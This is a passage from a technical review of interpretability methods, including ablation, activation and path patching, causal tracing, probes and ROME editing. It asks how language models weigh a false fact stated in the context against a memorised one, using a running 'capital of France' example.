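Here $\lambda$ is the position on their scale, "own" is a constant baseline, and $\gamma$ is the unit's fixed response to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that those units opposed the signal even in the undamaged model. A backup that switched on only after damage should have stayed flat and then risen. The straight lines predicted the intermediate steps fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might too. They picked the units because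 they write words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of opposing to supporting units may not hold elsewhere.

Ablating components one at a time misses those whose role depends on others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one. This ranking was only slightly better than chance at identifying eight known backup heads (an AUC of 0.60). Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name mover heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

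Replacing the outputs of more heads can even do less damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the name task with outputs from another prompt, which lowered the correct name's lead by 4.7. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7.

### Blocking attention

An experimenter can also leave every component in place and block attention between two positions. On the France prompt, this means stopping the answer position from attending to the token "Rome" in chosen layers. If the margin falls, the model was using that direct route. If it doesn't, information about "Rome" may have reached the answer position indirectly, with an early head copying it to the question mark and a later head copying it from there. Paraselli and colleagues block attention from layer 0 up to layer $k$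 and vary $k$, which shows how the effect builds up with depth.

The way attention is blocked affects the result. A head's attention weights sum to one, so masking "Rome" before the softmax also increases attention to the other tokens, and the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes. Ortu and colleagues avoided this by changing weights after the softmax, although they mostly scaled weights up instead of removing them.

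### Swapping values between runs

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another run of the same model, which allows a more specific question than ablation. To find what carries the context answer on the France prompt, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt with "Madrid" in place of "Rome", and save every component's output.
2. Run the original "Rome" prompt, but overwrite one component's output at one position with the saved value.
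3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the scores of "Rome", "Madrid" and "Paris".
4. Repeat for each component and position of interest.

If a patch lowers "Rome" and raises "Madrid", the component carries information about which city the context named. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and both contain a conflict, so the result doesn't show that the component determines whether the model answers from context or memory. To trace the memorised answer, the experimenter could keep "Rome" and change "France" to "Spain" throughout, so that the memorised answer becomes "Madrid".

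The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a value from the altered prompt into the original one tests whether the original value was necessary for the behaviour, while copying the original value into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose either of two heads can deliver "Rome" alone. Corrupting one changes nothing, since the other still works, but restoring either one brings "Rome" back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

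Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two effects differ by exactly an interaction term, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Let $m(p, c)$ be the margin when the network runs on prompt $p$ but the component has its value from prompt $c$. With $R$ for the "Rome" prompt and $M$ for the "Madrid" one:

$$\underbrace{[m(R,R)-m(R,M)]}_{\text{corrupting}} - \underbrace{[m(M,R)-m(M,M)]}_{\text{restoring}} = \text{interaction}$$

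They ranked attention heads by the effect of patching in each direction and compared the two rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more, it was 0.15. So two careful patching studies can reach different conclusions about which heads are important just because they patch in opposite directions. Changing only one city keeps the prompts similar, which should reduce this disagreement.

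A patch's effect in an otherwise unchanged network may also not predict its effect once another part of the network changes. For example, a late feed-forward layer might change the margin by −2.0 when attention has delivered a strong signal for "Rome", but by −0.3 when it hasn't. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally can't detect this kind of interaction. They propose measuring the later component's effect both before and after a change to the earlier one. When they did this for two connected heads in the name task, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. It suggests that such interactions can be small, but their size in the memory conflict still has to be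 measured.

Another risk is that a patch produces the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models that were inactive on ordinary prompts but could respond to unnatural internal values. Interventions that an algorithm had optimised to change the answer often worked through these pathways, which accounted for 81% to 100% of successes on one task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unnatural activity in individual neurons. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

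### When a patch removes the conflict

Jiao and colleagues argue against using patching at all to find the components that resolve a conflict. If the experimenter patches a component that encodes the conflict, using a prompt with no conflict, the later layers no longer have two answers to choose between. The output changes because the conflict is gone, but the experimenter could mistake the patched component for the one that makes the choice. Jiao and colleagues expect this to produce systematic false positives.

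The same thing could happen on the France prompt. Suppose the model answers "Rome", and one head copies the city from the context to the answer position. Patching this head from a prompt that correctly names Paris makes the model answer "Paris". The patch works by changing which city the head copies, so the head can appear to decide between context and memory even if that decision happens many layers later.

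The argument applies only to patches from conflict-free prompts. An experimenter could instead patch from a run that contains the same false sentence but produces the other answer, for example because the question is worded differently. Both answers then remain available, and the patch can show which components change the choice between them. The patch would also carry over other effects of the new wording, so the experiment would need controls for them.

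Jiao and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find the late-layer attention heads that pushed the model towards the misleading example's answer, then ablated them as a causal check. Accuracy improved by up to a relative 10% in the smallest model, but by only about 2% in Qwen3-4B. The ablation has a weakness similar to the one they see in patching, because removing a head that brings in misleading evidence also makes the conflict easier to resolve.

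Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, kept the prompt identical by patching between two copies of a model. They trained one copy on contradictory biographies of invented people and the other on consistent ones, then moved values from the consistent copy to the conflicted one. In GPT-2 XL, patching the best single attention layer changed the answer in 21% of cases, compared with 24% for ordinary patching. Differences between prompts can't explain the 21%, but Jiao and colleagues' objection still applies because the values come from a model that never had the conflict.

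### Separating direct and indirect effects

Suppose patching a head changes the margin by 2.0. The head may have written towards "Rome" directly, or it may have changed what a later feed-forward layer wrote. Path patching separates these two routes by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) patches the sending head, freezes all the other heads at their original values, and saves the value the receiver computes. A final run of the original prompt then uses that saved value for the receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises this into a method for testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

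The 2022 procedure freezes the attention heads but lets the feed-forward layers recompute, so a head's "direct" effect on the output includes everything that passes through later feed-forward layers. This was reasonable for studying how heads interact, but for memory conflicts it merges the two explanations that researchers most want to separate. To separate them, researchers would have to freeze the feed-forward layers as well.

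A mediation test measures how much of an earlier component's effect passes through a later one, by changing the earlier component while holding the later one at its original value. Suppose blocking attention to the false sentence changes the margin between the two answers by −2.0 when everything afterwards recomputes, but by only −0.5 when the experimenter restores the original feed-forward outputs. The other −1.5 then depended on the feed-forward layers responding to the change. Paraselli and colleagues ran this test at the tokens naming the entity and found that, for entities named in text, most of the effect depended on the feed-forward layers. The restored outputs and the altered attention never occur together in a normal run, so the −1.5 may include some interaction between them.

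### First tokens and whole answers

All of these methods usually score one token, and an answer may have several. If the context says "New Delhi" and memory says "New York", both answers begin with "New". The margin at the first token is then zero in every layer, however strongly the model prefers one city. Even with distinct first tokens, a model that begins with "Rome" might continue "is wrong; the capital is Paris". The probability of a complete answer is a product over its tokens:

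$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

When an answer is longer than one token, the model computes each term of the margin in a separate step, at a new position with its own residual stream, so no single vector contains the whole margin. *Surrogate Fidelity* notes that its layer-by-layer scores are exact for single-token labels and only approximate for longer ones.

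Ortu and colleagues kept only facts with single-token answers, so the first-token score covered the whole answer. Pham and colleagues gave their invented universities and companies names with unique first tokens, checked those tokens against the full output, and compared complete answers when they used real facts. For existing conflict datasets, the minimum check is to generate the whole answer and confirm that it agrees with the first-token score.

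### Tests that would establish late override

Late override combines four claims, and no single method tests them all. A convincing study would test all four on the same model and prompts, and count complete answers.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" leads in the middle layers | Both lenses, with the cities' roles swapped as a control; then patch the middle-layer vector from a "Madrid" run | The lead vanishes after the swap, or the patch doesn't move the output from "Rome" towards "Madrid" |
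| Late components push towards memory | Direct logit attribution for every late head and feed-forward layer | Their contributions are near zero or favour "Rome" |
| The signal for "Rome" weakens | Track the score of "Rome" relative to unrelated cities, and separately the size of the whole vector | "Rome" keeps its score and "Paris" overtakes it |
| Late components cause the answer | Replace their outputs, singly and together, with averages over prompts about other countries and cities | The model still answers "Paris", or gives a third answer |

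The last test should replace late heads and late feed-forward layers as separate groups, then test for mediation between them. Otherwise, if a head acts through a feed-forward layer, the results could attribute all of the effect to the head or none of it. Replacing a whole group also leaves fewer later components to compensate for the change.

The prompts should include those on which the model gave the context answer, and some on which "Paris" already leads in the middle layers. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. Such layers would lower the score of "Rome" whenever it led, even if they stored nothing about France. When "Paris" leads, this general effect should lower its score, whereas a stored fact should raise it further.

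## How does a memorised fact build up across the layers?

When a prompt says only "The capital of France is", the model has to get "Paris" from its weights, and nothing in the context suggests a different answer. Most of what researchers know about this kind of recall comes from papers from 2020 to 2024 on models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters). According to these papers, feed-forward layers retrieve facts about France while the model processes the word "France", and attention heads later carry the relevant fact to the answer position. Newer models broadly fit this outline, though they seem to differ in how large a role attention plays.

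### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a feed-forward layer as a large set of memories. Each memory has a key vector $k_i$, which the layer compares with its input $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match:

$$u_l = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

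The function $f$ sets negative matches to zero or close to it. The model in the experiments had 4,096 memories in each of its 16 layers.

Each value vector changes the token scores in fixed proportions, and the match scales the change. Ignoring normalisation, memory $i$ adds $m_i\,(w_t \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of token $t$, where $m_i$ is the match, $v_i$ is the value vector and $w_t$ is the token's unembedding row. If $w_t \cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for "Paris" and the match is 2, the logit of "Paris" rises by 1, which multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 2.7.

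To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 memories at random and retrieved the training passages that best matched each key. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while in upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. In those upper layers, a value vector's top token matched the word that followed the key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a table of facts would give.

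Each layer also combines many memories. A typical input activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. So "Paris" is probably not stored in any single memory.

The 2020 paper raised the possibility that feed-forward layers might veto the leading token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that the layers more often promote tokens. They looked at the ten memories that contributed most in a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token took the lead and kept it, these memories raised its score by 1.3 on average, and the most favourable one raised it by 8.5. When a token lost the lead, they still raised its score by about 0.1 on average, so the layer had mostly raised other tokens' scores above it.

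The last two layers differed in that some of their strongest memories sharply lowered the leading token's score. The 2022 paper traces the extreme scores to the 1.7% of value vectors that promote either rare words or very common ones. This fits the general tendency McGrath and colleagues observed in late feed-forward layers.

The value vectors affect what the model writes. Strengthening ten that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" cut the rate of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, on prompts chosen to provoke them. More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found these memories nearly as interpretable as the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

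### Tracing a fact to the subject's last token

The memory formula doesn't tell us where in the network a particular fact comes in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal vector.
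2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector at one position and layer. Let the later layers recompute, and record how much of the answer's probability returns.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

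Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15, about a third of the way up, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues expected restoration to work at the answer position in the last layers, where the prediction is nearly complete, but were surprised by such a large effect at a much earlier layer and a different token.

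At the early site, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the answer position. Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream as before while keeping that token's feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers turn a representation of the Space Needle into facts about it, and that later computation no longer depends on those layers once they have done so.

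The method misses components that raise "Seattle" because the prompt asks for a city. The noise damages only the subject, so the words "is in downtown" stay intact in every run. These components therefore still raise "Seattle" in the noisy run, and restoring them recovers nothing. The averages also hide a lot of variation between facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many that peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range the averages indicate. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) likewise reports that many individual facts don't show the expected separation between an early feed-forward site and a late attention site.

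### Enrichment, relation and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out a sequence of steps that connects the two sites. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

The first step is subject enrichment. As the model processes the last token of "Beats Music", early feed-forward layers add many of the company's attributes to the residual stream at that token. To measure this, the researchers applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of these also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive feed-forward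 layers early in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, the answer position picks up the relation, which here is ownership. When the researchers blocked its attention to all non-subject tokens over a window of several layers, the correct answer's probability fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and the critical layers came later. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

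In the last step, attention heads extract the attribute. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the output of a layer's attention, projected by itself through the unembedding, had the model's final answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Feed-forward layers at the answer position extracted the answer for 31.3% of prompts, and in some of those cases attention had already extracted it.

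In the enriched vector at the subject, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, and the attention output moved it to first, so the heads do more than copy the strongest attribute. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's own weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Attention heads therefore also store some parametric knowledge, although many papers on memory conflicts treat it as confined to feed-forward layers.

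Enrichment still matters for extraction. When the researchers gave the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

### Adding up weak contributions

An extraction, as defined above, requires one layer's attention by itself to favour the right answer over every other token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that models mostly recall facts without any such decisive step. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its contribution to the answer into a part from the subject ("France") and a part from the relation words ("capital"). They did this mainly in Pythia-2.8B, on a small set of handwritten prompts.

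Some attention heads draw almost entirely on the subject and promote its attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Others draw on the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of capital cities, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the answer position also promoted many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

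The invented numbers in this table show the same pattern for "The capital of France is". Each row shows one contribution to the logits of three tokens.

| Contribution at the answer position | Paris | Rome | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head, from "France" | +2.0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Mixed head, from both | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Relation head, from "capital" | +1.0 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | +1.5 | +1.7 | 0 |
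| Sum | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

On its own, the subject head would produce "French", the relation head and the feed-forward layers would each produce "Rome", and only the mixed head would produce "Paris". Their sum puts "Paris" 2.6 ahead of "Rome" and would give it a probability of 89% if these were the only three tokens. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models tend to use this arrangement because adding several simple pieces of evidence is easier than learning one long chain of steps.

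The preference margin doesn't show all of this process. In the table, the feed-forward layers raise "Paris" by 1.5, but they contribute only +0.2 to the margin, slightly in favour of "Rome". Without them, "Rome" would be no closer to winning, and the main change would be a rise in "French" from 4% to 17%. An experimenter who compared only "Rome" with "Paris" would conclude that these layers do almost nothing.

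If late feed-forward layers raise all capitals by about the same amount, they can't be responsible for pushing the answer from "Rome" back to "Paris". But Chughtai and colleagues studied only part of what these layers do, and only on prompts where the context doesn't conflict with the memorised fact. They also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the heads' roles may be less distinct there.

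### Why a late rise doesn't identify its source

Suppose the logit lens shows the score of "Paris" climbing steeply in the upper layers. Late feed-forward layers could be raising the score directly, or attention heads could be copying "Paris" from the vector at "France". The extraction results suggest that heads could also supply "Paris" from their own weights when they attend to "France".

If the attention heads are copying the fact, then it first appeared in an earlier layer at a different token, and the late layers only moved it to the answer position. Describing this as a late memory overwriting the context would be misleading, even though the curve at the answer position looks the same in both cases.

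Removing components one at a time doesn't show where "Paris" comes from either, because it may depend on several of them. A better approach is to measure each component's contribution to the late rise with direct logit attribution, and then block the answer position's attention to "France" in the upper layers. If the rise disappears, that attention either carried the answer or was needed to produce it.

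In the France prompt, "France" appears in both the false sentence and the question. The model can enrich both mentions, so the experimenter has to block both. The second mention comes after "Rome", so attention can also bring the context answer to it. There is evidence that context can switch enrichment off.

### Does editing show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for the middle feed-forward layers. If a fact is stored there, changing the weights there should change the fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a lookup table that returns a value for each key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they compute the key $k_*$ that the layer normally produces at the subject's last token and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Then they make a small change to the matrix:

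$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

$C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which helps keep the edit from changing other facts. $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the one the layer returned before the edit.

Across 7,500 false facts edited into GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects.

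Those results compare averages. Hase and colleagues tested 652 individual facts in GPT-J and found that tracing a fact to a layer did not predict whether editing that layer would work for that fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

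ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so the headline result left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on reworded prompts and on similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter most. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

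Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where a run of the model carries the information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some of them do. This makes sense because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the rest. Chughtai and colleagues cite a similar suggestion, that an edit may simply insert a "loud" fact. Hase and colleagues also say that tracing identifies the right token, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

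*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* adds that the edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B often failed to carry over when the test reversed the fact or used a synonym. The failure to reverse is unsurprising on the additive account, because heads look up "Paris" from "France", and nothing in that process helps the model get from "Paris" to "France". Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in one direction only. The failure with synonyms is a more serious problem, since an edit that changed the model's knowledge should still work when the wording changes.

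I think editing is poor evidence about where a model stores a fact. The evidence for enrichment still stands, because it comes from restoring and removing activity during recall. Similarly, if a researcher makes a model answer "Rome" by intervening at layer 20, this doesn't show that the model normally resolves the conflict between a memorised fact and the context there.

### What newer models confirm and change

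The two sites also appear in models other than GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four models in the study had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests, according to the paper, that they spread recall over more of the network. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes a similar but broader claim in its title.

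The role of early attention is less settled. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled layers one at a time in four models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the early feed-forward layers sharply reduced recall. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, disabling the early attention layers also sharply reduced recall, and the paper concludes that these models store many of their facts there.

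That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A second test in the same paper severed components instead, and in the Qwen model this gave a drop of 84% for feed-forward layers and only 8% for attention. According to the paper, the first test is more reliable. But early attention also joins the pieces of a name together, so a model without it may fail to recognise the subject, regardless of where the model stores the facts.

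Mixture-of-experts models divide each feed-forward layer into many separate "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. The sum over memories therefore covers only the chosen experts, so the model can fail to recall a fact if it selects the wrong ones. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts causal tracing to this design.

### Two contradictory facts in one model

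A model can also memorise two answers to the same question. Pham and colleagues set this up in their invented biographies by giving 1,000 people two contradictory entries and another 1,000 only one.

Under the logit lens, the next-token predictions of both the conflicted and the consistent copy of GPT-2 XL became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the consistent copy's predictions continued to grow more certain, while the conflicted copy's grew less certain. Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern near the end of the network. No prompt in this experiment contradicted the model's memory, so late competition between two answers is not specific to conflicts with the context.

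Patching a single attention layer from the consistent copy worked best in the last few layers. In the three models other than GPT-2 XL, it changed the answer in 59% to 67% of cases. With real facts instead of invented ones, this fell to between 27% and 43%. Selecting individual heads worked better. Amplifying the 30 heads that most favoured the losing answer made that answer win in 84% to 99% of the invented cases and 48% to 78% of the real ones.

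Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that deal with conflicts in general. They patched only the heads that ranked among the most important in at least half of the conflicts. With real facts, this changed the answer in just 3% to 29% of cases. They conclude that models probably have no dedicated mechanism for resolving such conflicts. Separate sets of heads retrieve the two answers, and the stronger signal determines the output, much as the additive account predicts.

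Their claim that the conflict arises in the final layers is less well supported. They patched only at the last token of the prompt and focused on attention, leaving the feed-forward layers largely unexamined. Early feed-forward layers could have added both universities to the vector at the person's name long before layer 40. The conflict would then have appeared at the answer position only when the late attention heads extracted both universities.

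## How does the context's answer enter the residual stream, and what weakens it?

In the France prompt, the context answer "Rome" starts at its own token, and attention has to carry it to the answer position. The best-understood copying heads are induction heads. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), when token A appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token B that followed it the first time and predicts B again.

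An induction head can copy the context's answer when the prompt repeats itself, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The last token is "is", and "Rome" followed the earlier "is", so the head copies "Rome". In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the three strongest induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, counting from zero.

Copying the context's answer is harder in the question form, because the prompt ends in "A:" and the token after the earlier colon was "What". A head that matched tokens literally would copy "What", so it has to match on meaning to find "Rome". A literal match doesn't guarantee copying either. Qwen3-14B almost always preferred the memorised capital after the ending "Of course, the capital of France is", even though that ending repeats the wording of the false sentence.

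### Copying by meaning

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced this kind of matching in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments. Each prompt ends with a new sentence, and the model has to supply its label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

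In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. In layers 10–23, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) into the label token after it.
2. At the answer position, two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of the work of encoding the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose class matches and copy them to the answer position.
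4. Heads in the last six layers turn much of what the readers collected into token scores.

An attention head uses each position's key to set how strongly it attends there, and copies content from that position's value. To test the two separately, Gao and Gao first swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then patched only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 from the swapped run into the original run. This reproduced 86% of the swap's effect on the answer. When they instead changed the class of one sentence and kept its label, most of the effect went through the keys. The label token therefore holds both the label and a description of what it labels. By analogy, the token "Rome" would carry a mark such as "capital of France" that later heads could use to locate it, although Gao and Gao didn't test facts stated in the context.

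The copied answer can also be present before it shows up in the token scores. In one set of prompts, the correct label led the other by 0.68. Direct logit attribution assigned +0.66 to attention in the last six layers, −0.11 to the late feed-forward layers, and only +0.14 to attention in layers 21–29, where most of the reading happens. But when Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer, the margin moved 60% of the way to that prompt's margin. A logit lens could easily miss an answer at this stage. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the readers' effect didn't depend on later layers.

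Many attention heads share the work of copying the answer from the context. Removing the most important of these heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.09, while removing twenty lowered it by 0.74. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven of them. Ablating heads one at a time could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that nothing in the network copies the answer.

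These experiments come closest to a conflict with memory when the labels are real words, such as "animal" and "food", attached to the wrong sentences. In Qwen3-4B, the examples in the prompt contributed 2.87 to the margin and the words' usual meanings reduced it by 2.52, leaving only 0.35 in favour of the context's answer. The copying heads carried the contribution from the examples but not the effect of the usual meanings.

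### A gate that responds to repetition

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. Many heads then attend to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. If "Rome" has an attention score of $L$, the sink has a score of $S$, and all other tokens together contribute $r$, the share of attention that goes to "Rome" is

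$$p = \frac{e^{L}}{e^{L} + e^{S} + r}$$

With invented values of $L = 2$, $S = 3$ and $r = 1$, "Rome" gets 26% of the head's attention. If $S$ falls to 0, "Rome" gets 79%, so the head copies about three times as much of it, although nothing at that token has changed.

Gao and Gao found a direction that acts in this way in the residual stream at the answer position, and they call it a gate. It responds to whether any label in the prompt appears more than once. The residual stream measured about +18 along this direction for prompts with repeated labels, and about −21 for otherwise identical prompts with no repeats. So the gate doesn't detect whether the context is relevant or true.

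Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeats lowered the sink's score relative to the matching label by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. In a related test, one reader's attention to the sink fell from 0.91 to 0.37, and the correct label's margin rose by 0.58. When Gao and Gao kept the direction out of the readers' queries (the vectors that determine where they attend), the margin still rose by 0.43. So only about a quarter of the gate's effect passed through the queries, and the paper doesn't identify the routes for the rest.

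The source of the signal is also uncertain. Removing sixteen early heads that detect repeated tokens lowered the gate from +18.3 to −0.3 in one experiment, but only to +13 in another, which Gao and Gao describe as the same removal.

The gate's strength varies between models. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels on 10% of prompts and Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67%. Small models that Gao and Gao trained from scratch developed a gate only when copying an unrepeated label was a mistake in the training data.

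"Rome" appears only once in the France prompt. If a similar gate controls the copying of facts, stating the false sentence twice should make the model follow it more often. Fouilhé and colleagues found this in the Pythia models, but a second copy also gives the heads another place to read from, so their result is only weak evidence for a gate.

### When the context's answer arrives

In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to look for context knowledge in each layer of three Llama 2 models. They chose 50 well-known facts, and for each one had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. They gave the model a passage followed by a question, then used a probe at each question token and layer to predict whether the passage supported the true answer or the false one.

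Their measure is the number of bits by which the vector $h_l$ reduces the probe's uncertainty about the kind of passage, $Y$:

$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h_l)$$

With two equally common kinds of passage, the maximum is 1 bit. In the lower layers, the tokens that named the subject or relation held more of this information than the other question tokens, but the other tokens overtook them in the upper layers. This suggests that the context's answer may reach the second mention of "France" before it reaches the answer position. The answer could therefore already affect the model's representation of France when heads extract the memorised capital.

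A probe can succeed here without detecting a candidate answer, because a passage about a film director differs in many ways from one about a graphic designer. The chat models also mostly followed the false passages and gave the true answer in only 5% to 15% of cases, so these results mainly describe cases where the context overrides memorised knowledge.

Ju and colleagues then gave the 70-billion-parameter chat model something it couldn't have memorised, one of four random passwords for "the president's laptop". They placed up to five irrelevant passages after the relevant one and probed the last token of the question. With four possible passwords, the probe could recover at most 2 bits of information about the answer.

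| Layers | No irrelevant passages | One to five irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | 1.08 bits | −0.53 to −0.11 |
| 45–49 | 1.83 bits | 1.50 to 1.89 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 bits | 0.43 to 0.85 |

(A negative value means that the probe did worse with the vector than without it.) Ju and colleagues say the middle layers gradually forget the password. But the information was back by layers 45–49, and the model still answered correctly almost 100% of the time. A simpler explanation is that the password stayed available at other tokens and reached the last one later. In the final layers, the probe's information fell by about half from its peak even without irrelevant text, so a late decline in a probe's reading doesn't show that the context's answer is weakening.

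### Locating the passage but answering wrongly

A model can also encode where the answer is in the prompt and still get it wrong. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, call this "know but don't tell". In one task, the prompt listed 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. In another, it had to answer a question from 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers tested whether linear probes at the last token could predict the position of the right pair or document in the list.

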